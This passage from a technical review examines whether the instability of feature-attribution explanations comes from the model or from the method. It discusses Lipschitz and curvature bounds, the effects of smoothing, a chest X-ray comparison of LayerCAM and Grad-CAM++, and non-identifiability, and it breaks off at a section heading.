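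The conclusion also depends on how the method fills in missing features. The bound holds for a fixed baseline and for values drawn from the data as a whole. Conditional Shapley values instead draw the missing features from cases that resemble the input, and for these Lin and colleagues have to replace the constant L with L + 2BM. B is the largest absolute value of the output, and M measures how quickly the likely values of the missing features change as the known ones change. For two standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.99, their formula gives M ≈ 5, so if L and B are both 1, the constant rises from 1 to about 11. Strong correlations between features in the data can therefore make conditional Shapley values jump even when the model is smooth.

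In practice, the bound is usually too loose to show whether the model or the method is responsible for the instability. A greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels has d = 10,000, so for p = 2 the factor 2√d is 200. If the model's probability can change by at most 0.1 between two images (Lr = 0.1), the Shapley values can be up to 20 apart without violating the bound. But two sets of non-negative scores that each sum to at most 1 can't be more than √2 apart, even if all the credit moves from one pixel to another. For such scores, a violation is possible only when Lr is below about 0.007, and even then only for an extreme change.

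Khan and colleagues measured this slack for seven datasets and four types of classifier. They estimated how often the outputs for nearby inputs stayed within various limits, and from that calculated the minimum share of pairs whose explanations should be similar. The actual share was always higher, as the theorem requires. For SHAP, the average gap ranged from 0.04 to 0.76, and on handwritten digits it was between 0.44 and 0.52. Lin and colleagues call their own bounds "overly conservative" in many cases, and add that the Lipschitz constant of a realistic network takes a lot of computation to determine.

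The theorem does not account for sampling error. If each estimated attribution may be off by as much as e, two estimates can differ by 2e even when the exact attributions are identical. Anyone who wants to show that the instability comes from the model therefore has to estimate e from reruns and add 2e to the bound. The reasoning also does not apply to every method that removes features. LIME for tabular data can first sort each feature into bins, and Khan and colleagues note that two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge may then get completely different explanations, however smooth the classifier is.

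### Gradients depend on curvature

A Lipschitz constant limits how steep a function is, but stable gradients also require a limit on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes. The max function, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet its gradient can flip between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work this out for a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where w holds the weights and H is the activation function. The gradient is H′(w·x) times w. Between two inputs a distance r apart, w·x changes by at most ‖w‖r, so H′ changes by at most that amount times the largest value of |H″|. Multiplying by the length of w gives

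$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \;\le\; \max_z |H''(z)| \;\lVert w \rVert^2\, r$$

Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so there is no finite limit on how fast the gradient can change there. Softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^{βz}), is a smooth version of ReLU that bends more sharply as β increases. Its slope never exceeds 1, so with weights of length 1 the Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for any β, but its largest second derivative is β/4. Moving the input a distance r can therefore change the gradient by at most 2.5r when β = 10 and at most 250r when β = 1,000. Two models can thus have the same Lipschitz constant while the limits on how much their gradients can change differ by a factor of 100. For integrated gradients, the corresponding limit depends on the model's steepness and curvature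 and on the distance from the input to the baseline.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, give a geometric account that covers deeper networks. All the inputs with one particular output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the perpendicular a long way while the output stays exactly the same. If n(x) is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

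$$\lVert n(x) - n(x') \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(x, x')$$

where λ_max is the strongest curvature of the surface nearby and d_g is the length of the shortest path along it. For max(x₁, x₂) = 1.01 the "surface" is two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (1.01, 1.01). The points (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01) lie on either side of the corner, only 0.02 apart along the lines, and the gradient turns by 90 degrees between them. ReLU networks have many such corners, where the curvature is infinite. The path along a folded surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two inputs, so two images that look the same may get very different gradients even without a sharp corner.

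A sequel, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), extends the analysis to cases where the output changes slightly, and *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) shows that a model's curvature, suitably scaled, limits the relative change in its gradient. This is a better argument for attributing the instability to the model than the bound on Shapley values, because gradients have practically no estimator error. When a gradient changes a lot over a tiny distance, the model's slope really has changed, though it is still unclear whether the slope is worth knowing.

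### What smoothing costs

If the model is smooth, stable attributions need no extra work. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of explanations depends on the robustness of the model. If the model is not robust, averaging over a neighbourhood of the input always makes the explanations more robust but can make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and support their theory with experiments on six explanation methods and four types of network.

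The function max(x₁, x₂) shows the drawback of smoothing. The gradient at each of SmoothGrad's noisy copies is (1, 0) if x₁ is still larger and (0, 1) if it isn't. With independent normal noise of standard deviation σ on both numbers, the average score of x₁ is Φ((x₁ − x₂)/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the average score of x₂ is 1 minus that.

| Noise σ | Scores at (1.01, 1.00) | Scores at (1.00, 1.01) |
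|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

The scores in the last row are almost perfectly stable, but they misstate the slope at both points. At (1.01, 1.00), a small change to x₁ has twice the effect that a score of 0.5 implies, and a small change to x₂ has none. The smoothed scores are the correct gradient of a different function, the average of max over nearby points. Dombrowski and colleagues similarly propose computing the explanation on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, while the original still makes the predictions. For a one-layer network, they prove that this equals SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise.

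Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, describe such smoothed functions as surrogates and measure the resulting "explanation gap". ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes base a prediction on individual pixels. The grain in a plain gradient map then reflects this behavior, which a cleaner map leaves out.

Not everyone finds that smoothing lowers faithfulness. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, accept that a constant explanation would be perfectly stable and worthless, but show that a restrained amount of smoothing can improve stability and fidelity together. Their measure of infidelity uses the attribution to predict how the output will respond to sizeable changes in the input, and averages the squared errors:

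$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here I is the change to the input and φ is the attribution. For max at (1.01, 1.00) again, with one number at a time raised or lowered by 0.1, the plain gradient (1, 0) has an infidelity of about 0.0041 and the smoothed scores (0.5, 0.5) about 0.0021, so smoothing roughly halves the error. If the numbers change by only 0.005, the plain gradient predicts every resulting change in max exactly, but the smoothed scores don't.

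Tan and Tian's result is compatible with that of Yeh and colleagues. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) show that, under certain settings, Tan and Tian's measure of faithfulness is equivalent to closeness to the plain gradient. Under those settings, any departure from the gradient counts as a loss of faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues consider larger changes, which the slope at a single point predicts poorly. Whether smoothing reduces faithfulness therefore depends on how large a change the explanation is meant to predict.

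Tadesse and colleagues consider faithfulness, robustness, smoothness across neighbouring features, and simplicity. All four can be maximized together only if the function is linear, because otherwise the gradient varies with the input. They cite user studies in which people did better with faithful explanations when auditing a model for compliance, and with robust ones when reasoning about what would happen if the input were different. They also found that increasing SmoothGrad's noise doesn't reliably trade one property for the other. An auditor who wants to know whether a network depends on a few stray pixels should probably leave the gradient unsmoothed.

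### Training smoother networks

If the model causes the instability, smoother networks should have more stable attributions when the attribution method is held fixed. The experiments that test this prediction vary the network, whereas Repetto and colleagues compared ten methods on a fixed network.

Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network three times on the same data, once with a strict cap on each layer's Lipschitz constant, once with a loose cap and once with no cap. They measured how often nearby inputs had similar explanations under SHAP and two other methods that remove features. With stricter caps, every pair of nearby inputs met a tighter standard of similarity. Lin and colleagues used weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, which lowers an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. More weight decay gave more stable Shapley values on wine-quality data and handwritten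 digits, regardless of how they filled in missing features.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) made the largest recent comparison for gradients in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and searched near each image for the small change that most altered the gradient's direction while hardly affecting the output. Their sensitivity score ranges from 0, when the gradient's direction never changes, to about 2.

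| Treatment of the network | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.61 | 77% |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 78% |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 0.11 | 84% |
| Higher learning rate | 0.10 | 83% |
| Softplus instead of ReLU from the start | 0.10 | 75% |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 0.00 | 10% |

Adversarial training uses images altered to mislead the network. The higher learning rate reduces curvature indirectly. Large training steps push the network toward solutions where its error changes less sharply with its weights, and under certain assumptions these solutions also have less curvature with respect to the input. Raising the learning rate adds no training time, whereas the gradient penalty made training about four times slower.

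Every row used the same attribution method, so the differences came from the networks. With ordinary training, the scores varied widely around 0.61, so some images had stable gradients even without any change to training. The gradients of the network in the last row never changed direction, but that network was guessing among the ten classes, so stability does not imply quality. Vision transformers had less room to improve, since their sensitivity was only 0.11 after ordinary training, compared with 0.07 with a modified version of the higher learning rate.

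Bhusal and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how fast accuracy fell. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the faithfulness score for plain gradients, where higher is better, was 0.20 for ordinary networks, 0.23 for adversarially trained networks, and 0.24 for adversarially trained networks with a built-in layer that blurs the internal feature maps. Results on the other datasets were mixed, but the more stable attributions were not consistently less faithful. That fits Tan and Tian's distinction, because the gradient of a smoother network is stable without any averaging.

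On Imagenette, however, adversarial training cut accuracy on unaltered images from 96.3% to 70.8%, and the blurring layer brought it down to 66.6%. The stable maps also describe the new network, so a hospital can't use them to find out what the network it has been running for the past year relied on.

In the same experiments, adversarial training made the maps more similar under random noise but worsened a second measure, the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the output. Lower is better on this measure, and for plain gradients it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on pictures of clothing and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the output barely changes. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because adversarial training reduces the change in the output, which is the ratio's denominator.

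### Robust predictions and stable explanations can come apart

Early experiments suggested that robustness to attack and stable attributions go together. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) trained networks to keep their attributions stable and found that their predictions resisted attacks about as well as those of networks trained to resist them. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020), an adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave fairly robust gradient maps on ImageNet.

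In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) doubted that the two are strongly linked. They first trained CIFAR-10 networks with increasing emphasis on resisting attacks. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 35%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 79% to 60%. To test the explanations, they tried to make one image's explanation map resemble another's. The remaining distance between the maps nearly doubled, from 6.2 to 11.6 in their units, so both kinds of robustness seemed to increase together.

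But the starting distances also grew, from 10.4 to 18.6. The attack closed about 40% of the gap for the ordinary network and 38% for the most robust one. Most of the apparent gain came from the maps being further apart at the start, and Chen, Huang and colleagues give the same explanation.

They then added a training term that directly penalised changes in the map under random noise. This made the explanations easier to attack but left accuracy under attack unchanged. The first effect is odd if low curvature protects explanations. The penalty may have made the maps of different images more alike, closer to the worthless constant explanation, so that an attacker had to change them less. The unchanged accuracy is harder to explain away, and is good evidence that one kind of robustness can change without the other. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* adds that adversarially trained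 networks have more robust attributions on small datasets but lose this advantage on larger ones, which fits poorly with the earlier ImageNet result.

None of this contradicts the theorems, because a robust label doesn't guarantee a stable gradient. For example, a classifier with one input could give a class the probability 0.9 + 0.001·sin(1000x). The probability always stays between 0.899 and 0.901, so no change to x can alter the label. But its slope, cos(1000x), swings between −1 and 1 and changes sign about every 0.003, so the gradient is useless as a stable explanation. Conversely, a steep linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, but a small nudge near the boundary can flip its label. An engineer who wants stable gradients has to control curvature, and good accuracy under attack doesn't show that the curvature is limited.

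Even low curvature helps only some attribution methods. Vision transformers contain attention layers, which assign weights to parts of the image, and some attribution methods use these weights as scores. In the usual design, the weights have to sum to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that how much these scores can change depends on how concentrated the weights can become, not on the network's curvature. Higher learning rates, which had steadied the gradients, let the attention concentrate on fewer parts of the image, and the attention scores then moved more under attack. When the researchers removed the requirement that the weights sum to 1 and chose a suitable activation function, higher learning rates steadied the attention scores too.

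## The case that stability belongs to the model and method together

In the vision transformers, a higher learning rate made the gradients more stable but the attention scores less stable. We therefore can't say whether those networks have stable attributions without naming the attribution method. Elangovan and Ting argue that this is true in general, and compare stability to statistical significance, which means nothing until the researcher names the test. In their view, anyone who claims that a model's explanations are stable must either check the claim with several attribution methods or limit it to the method used.

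It is hard to object to naming the method, but Elangovan and Ting's results only partly support their further conclusion that stability is a property of the model and method together rather than of the model alone.

### The chest X-ray experiment

Elangovan and Ting trained three image networks, InceptionV3, DenseNet201 and ResNet50V2, to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. All three started from weights learned on ImageNet photographs. Elangovan and Ting trained only the final classification layer for the first ten passes through the training data, then let every layer change for the next ten. They compared the heat maps after pass 8 with those after pass 19, when all three networks separated the classes almost perfectly. Of 3,354 test images, they kept the 2,430 that all three networks classified correctly at both points, so a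 changed map could not simply reflect a corrected mistake.

They made the maps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which both combine the internal feature maps of a late convolutional layer. These are the average overlaps (IoU) between the earlier and later maps, where 1 means that the same region stayed highlighted:

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
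| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Elangovan and Ting call this a "complete architectural reversal", but only the top two networks swap places, and ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods. In a standard two-way breakdown of the variation among the six scores, differences between the networks account for about 82%, the overall difference between the methods for 13%, and the interaction between network and method for only 5%. Most of the 82% comes from ResNet50V2's low scores. Without ResNet50V2, the choice of network accounts for about 3% of the variation and the interaction for about 42%.

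The swap in first place is also fragile. The three networks rank in the same order under both methods for normal lungs, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity, and the order changes only for pneumonia. The overall averages give rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, with 4% of the test images, counts for 53% of each score. If we leave tuberculosis out and keep the other weights in proportion, DenseNet201 leads under LayerCAM too, by about 0.79 to 0.78. If every image counts equally, InceptionV3 leads under LayerCAM by 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting class as a negligible effect.

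The method clearly affects the size of the scores, though. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap falls from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's falls only from 0.825 to 0.818. A hospital that checked InceptionV3's stability with one method but showed doctors maps from the other would misjudge how much those maps had changed.

ResNet50V2 ranks last on the overlap score under both methods, which points to a real difference between the trained networks, but the kind of difference depends on the measure. When Elangovan and Ting correlate the earlier and later maps pixel by pixel, ResNet50V2 ranks first under both methods, at 0.40 and 0.51. This may be because the overlap score counts every pixel above a low cutoff, which favours broad maps. Two maps that each cover 90% of an image have an overlap of at least 0.8, wherever their peaks are. Anyone who calls a model's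 attributions stable therefore has to specify the measure as well as the method.

Some of the drift should be real, because the weights changed between the two phases. After pass 8, the convolutional layers still had the weights they had learned from photographs, and by pass 19 training could have changed all of them. InceptionV3 also had the most left to learn. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's rose from 0.935 to 0.941. A network can classify an image correctly twice for different reasons, so a faithful map might well have moved even though the experiment kept only correctly classified images. Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that DenseNet201's links between all its layers keep its maps consistent. But the experiment has only one trained network of each design, and another training run might give a different order.

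### Two closely related methods

Elangovan and Ting attribute the different scores to fundamentally different computational objectives. The formulas of the two methods are very similar, however. Let A^k_ij be the activation of feature map k at position (i, j), and let g^k_ij be the gradient of the class score with respect to it. LayerCAM, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, designed to give reliable maps at different layers of a network, weights each activation by its own gradient if that gradient is positive. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) writes it as

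$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Grad-CAM++ uses one weight for each whole feature map:

$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad w_k = \sum_{a,b} \alpha^k_{ab}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ab})$$

The factors α are meant to give some positions more say than others, and their derivation involves second and third derivatives of the score. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, show that the version in common software reduces to

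$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij}\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

Lerma and Lucas ran 10,000 photographs through a standard network and found that the second term in the denominator was usually tiny, so α was nearly always close to ½. In practice, therefore, Grad-CAM++ adds up the positive gradients across each feature map, while LayerCAM uses them position by position. They also found a few values of α with magnitudes above a million, because the denominator can come close to zero.

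For many networks, even the remaining difference disappears. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, consider networks that average each final feature map into a single number and then apply one last layer. If that layer gives feature map k the weight w_k, and the map has Z positions, the gradient is w_k/Z at every position. They prove that Grad-CAM then gives the same map as HiResCAM, which doesn't average the gradients, because averaging a constant doesn't change it. For the same reason, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are nearly identical when α is close to ½.

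The standard InceptionV3 ends in this way, directly after the layer that Elangovan and Ting used. The two methods should therefore have given it almost the same scores, but they gave it 0.777 and 0.643. A modified final classifier or a software error might explain the gap. Comparing the two maps on a single fixed copy of the network would be a quick check. Without that check, the InceptionV3 result, which produces the swap at the top of the table, is weak evidence that the methods have different objectives.

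A comparison between less similar methods would be more informative. Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, examined 17 procedures for adjusting a tissue-classifying network to unlabelled images from a new source, including no adjustment. They ranked the procedures by how little each changed the network's attribution maps over 2,958 runs. They mainly used integrated gradients, and added Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and a method based on attention weights to test whether the ranking depended on the attribution method. Four of the 17 procedures leave the network's main body untouched and would probably rank highest under any attribution method, so this test has to rest on the other 13.

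### Why different methods give different answers

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a general account of why methods disagree. They show that eight common methods all approximate the model f near an input x₀ with a simple model g, usually a linear one. Each method finds

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

Here ξ is a random change to the input and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g on the changed input. The methods differ in the changes they consider and in the mismatch they penalise:

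| Method | Changed inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | Noise of a chosen size | Slope |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Slope |
| LIME | Features switched off, mostly a few at a time | Output |
| KernelSHAP (Shapley values) | Features switched off, with Shapley weights | Output |

For a curved function, a good approximation over one set of changes can be a poor one over another. Take f(x) = x² on the range from 0 to 2, with straight lines as the simple models. At x = 1 the tangent is 2x − 1. Between 0.9 and 1.1 it is never off by more than 0.01, but at 0 and 2 it is off by 1. The best line for the whole range is 2x − 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5 but is off by 0.5 at x = 1.

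Han and colleagues generalise this in a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the worst error, over all possible inputs, of the best model in the simple class G. In the example, it is 0.5. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least d(f, G). To prove this, they choose a neighbourhood that includes the input where the explanation does worst. It is therefore futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. If f belongs to the simple class, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any error.

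This theorem can't support Elangovan and Ting's claim that it explains why LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ rank the networks differently. Han and colleagues explicitly exclude Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ from their framework because they consider these methods' attributions partly independent of the model. The theorem also concerns how well an explanation fits one fixed model, and does not predict how much the explanation will change when the model is fine-tuned. In addition, the neighbourhood where the explanation fits poorly may be far from any realistic input.

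Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace the disagreement to specific features of the model and the data. Their example is the model

$$f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$$

where x₁ is on average 0, x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x₄ tends to be close to x₃. Suppose x₁ = x₂ = 1. One kind of method measures what x₁ contributes on its own, with the other features averaged out. Since x₂ is as likely to be −1 as 1, the answer is 0. Another measures what is lost when x₁ alone is removed, and the answer is 3. Shapley values split the joint effect and give 1.5. All of these figures are correct. The gap between 0 and 3 exists because the effect of x₁ depends on x₂, and if we look only at cases with x₂ = 1, every method gives 3.

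Correlated features cause disagreement even without such interactions. If x₄ = 1, its contribution is 2 when a method draws the other features from the whole dataset. If the method draws them from similar cases, the contribution is about 2.76, because a high x₄ makes x₃ = 1 more likely. Herbinger and colleagues prove that methods which fill in missing features in the same way can differ only because of interactions between features, so disagreement between such methods is useful information about the model. The gradient and Shapley values of max(x₁, x₂) differ for a similar reason, because the effect of each input depends on the other.

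### Disagreement in practice

Elangovan and Ting cite Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, for the figure that 84% of practitioners encounter conflicting explanations. The figure comes from interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, 21 of whom said they had often run into some form of disagreement. All but one of the 25 thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, and the interviewees counted it as a disagreement when the top features, their order or their signs differed.

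Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on criminal-justice records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. They drew enough samples for the explanations to settle, so estimator error cannot explain much of the disagreement between methods. On the criminal-justice records, the input gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The framework of Han and colleagues predicts this pattern. For a linear model, the first pair returns the weights and the second returns the weights multiplied by the input values. With f = 2x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 5), the gradient is (2, 1) and gradient times input is (2, 5). The two methods rank different features first, although both describe the model exactly.

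On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 when they scored patches of the image, while that between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when they scored single pixels. A single rate of disagreement for attribution methods in general would therefore mean little. Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

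### Three objections to the position

Elangovan and Ting answer three opposing views. One is that a single method is enough if we choose it well for the network and the task. They reply that there is no accepted rule for choosing, and that stability under one method doesn't guarantee stability under others. The second point is true, but someone who favours a single method may not need that guarantee. A doctor who wants to know how the diagnosis would change if part of an image were hidden needs a method that measures that change, and the behaviour of a gradient map is irrelevant.

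Han and colleagues propose a rule for choosing a method. If the model is as simple as the explanation, a good method should recover it exactly. This favours the input gradient and SmoothGrad for continuous data, and LIME and KernelSHAP for yes-or-no features. In their experiments, the best method also depended on the neighbourhood. On data about life expectancy in different countries, the input gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the test added noise to features, while LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did best when it set features to zero. The rule does not cover Grad-CAM-type maps, so Elangovan and Ting are right that radiology lacks one for the methods it commonly uses. Their reply succeeds against a developer who claims stability in general, but not against one who names the question and the method.

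Elangovan and Ting reject the view that changes in the explanation don't matter as long as the predictions stay accurate. They argue that clinicians need explanations they can trust, and that a map which shifts while the answer stays correct reflects a reorganisation of the network's internal representations. They are right that accuracy alone doesn't settle whether explanations are stable. But the claim about reorganisation assumes that the drift comes from the model rather than the method, which the experiment was meant to test. If it does come from the model, stability is partly a property of the model. Drift also isn't always bad. A network newly trained on X-rays should probably process them differently than it did with features learned from photographs.

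The third view is that attribution methods measure different things, so disagreement among them is normal and can be informative. Elangovan and Ting largely accept this and argue that it strengthens their case, because results from one method then can't stand in for results from the others. That is a good argument for naming the method, but it weakens their further claim that a model is more trustworthy if its stability scores agree across methods. If the methods measure different things, a network's attributions may correctly be stable under one method and unstable under another.

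### Requiring two methods and penalising variance

Elangovan and Ting make four recommendations. Conferences and journals should require papers on explanation stability to report at least two attribution methods with different mathematical foundations. Regulators should have manufacturers specify the attribution method for a medical device and revalidate the device if the method changes. Developers choosing between equally accurate networks should prefer the one whose stability depends least on the method. Benchmarks should penalise networks whose stability scores vary between methods.

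The proposal for regulators follows most directly from the argument. If a device's maps are stable only under a particular method, approval should cover only that method. This proposal does not require the methods to agree, and it is compatible with the view that one well-chosen method is enough.

Requiring two methods has a more limited use. If a network comes last under two very different methods, as ResNet50V2 did under two similar ones, it becomes harder to blame either method for the result. But the two methods that Elangovan and Ting offer as mathematically different use gradients taken pixel by pixel and gradients pooled over the image, and for many networks these give nearly the same map. Pairing an input gradient with a method that removes features would be a more demanding test. Even then, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out, agreement between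 two methods cannot by itself establish that either is faithful to the model.

For the benchmark penalty, Elangovan and Ting take a network's stability score S under each of the methods in a set 𝒜 and compute the variance:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{method}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} (S_a - \bar S)^2, \qquad \text{Score} = \alpha \bar S - \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{method}}$$

S̄ is the average over the methods, and α and β weight the two terms. With α = β = 1, the published final scores are 0.736 for DenseNet201 and 0.675 for InceptionV3. But the overlaps in the table above give 0.694 for DenseNet201 and 0.706 for InceptionV3, which reverses the order. The published scores roughly match averages that count every image equally, whereas the table gives rare classes more weight. The penalty has little effect at this setting, since InceptionV3's variance is only about 0.0045. With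 the table's overlaps, β would have to be about 3.5 times α for DenseNet201 to score higher.

A more basic problem is that the formula treats every difference between methods as a defect. Penalising estimator error makes sense, but methods that estimate different quantities can disagree without any error. The formula would then penalise a network for having interactions between its features, even if the task requires them.

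Developers could also lower the variance without making any explanation more faithful. They could report two nearly identical methods, or use a network whose maps hardly respond to the input. They could even train for agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree. A network trained this way may have become simpler, with fewer interactions for the methods to disagree about, or it may only have learned to produce matching maps, and low variance alone would not show which. It would be better for benchmarks to list each method's stability score separately, along with what the method estimates.

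## The case that the evidence does not fix one attribution

A fourth position is that, even for a fixed model and a precise question, the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well. The earlier positions assume there is one right answer, even if a method misses it. When several explanations fit, a method returns one of them for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a random seed or the order of the method's steps, and a small change is enough to make it return another.

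Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the possible evidence would single out one value for it. If we can measure only the sum of two numbers, neither number is identifiable, however precisely we measure the sum. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the answers to many common questions about neural networks are not identifiable either.

### An output with two sufficient causes

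Its smallest example is a network with one input, which is on or off. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if A or B is on. Suppose the input is on, so A, B and the output are on too.

Switching off either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the output on, so a method that removes one component at a time scores both at 0. Shapley values average over both orders of adding the components. Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. As with max(x₁, x₂), both pairs of scores are correct.

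The ambiguity appears when we ask which circuit produces the output, because A and B can each reproduce the network's behaviour alone. A search could start with the whole network and discard every component it can do without. If it tests A first, it discards A, has to keep B, and returns {B}. If it tests B first, it returns {A}. The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0, although the model, the input and the standard of success were the same.

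Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If either child had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by this test neither throw seems to have broken it. Mueller contrasts this with preemption, where one rock arrives first and the other would have broken the bottle if the first had missed.

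### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run a great many statistical tests without correcting for the number. Interpretability methods can also return plausible explanations of networks with random weights, but *The Dead Salmons* traces such failures to four different problems:

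- Estimation error is the variation that comes from seeds, samples and settings, as when two runs of LIME pick different features.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as a straight line fits a sharply curved function.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between quantity and claim arises when researchers measure one thing and assert another. For example, they may show that a simple classifier can read a concept off a network's activations, and conclude that the network uses the concept.

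Larger samples and standard corrections deal with estimation error, and comparisons with randomised networks expose many of the mismatches, but neither gives a reason to choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

To say exactly what a tie is, *The Dead Salmons* treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network, which answers questions about it. An interpretability task then has three parts: a set of queries with weights μ, a class 𝓔 of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is

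$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where q(ℭ) is the true answer to query q for the network ℭ, and S_e(q) is the answer that e gives. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in 𝓔 has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed in advance to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on the queries and the admissible explanations as well as on the network.

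In the A-or-B network, let the input be on half the time, and let the explanations be the possible circuits, with everything outside the circuit switched off. One task asks only what the output is for each input. A richer task adds four interventions, which force A on, A off, B on and B off. With equal weight on all five queries, the errors are these:

| Circuit | Error on outputs alone | Error with interventions |
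|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| {A} | 0 | 0.2 |
| {B} | 0 | 0.2 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 |

The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match the model's outputs. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves {A} and {B}, and because the two components are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. Interventions can distinguish the three circuits. If the input is off and we force A on, the model's output comes on, but circuit {B} predicts that it stays off. Only {A, B} predicts every result correctly.

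A patching score is identifiable because the query that defines it has only one answer. But a high score does not establish that a component is *the* place where the network performs the task, because another component might perform it equally well.

### Too few questions or too many causes

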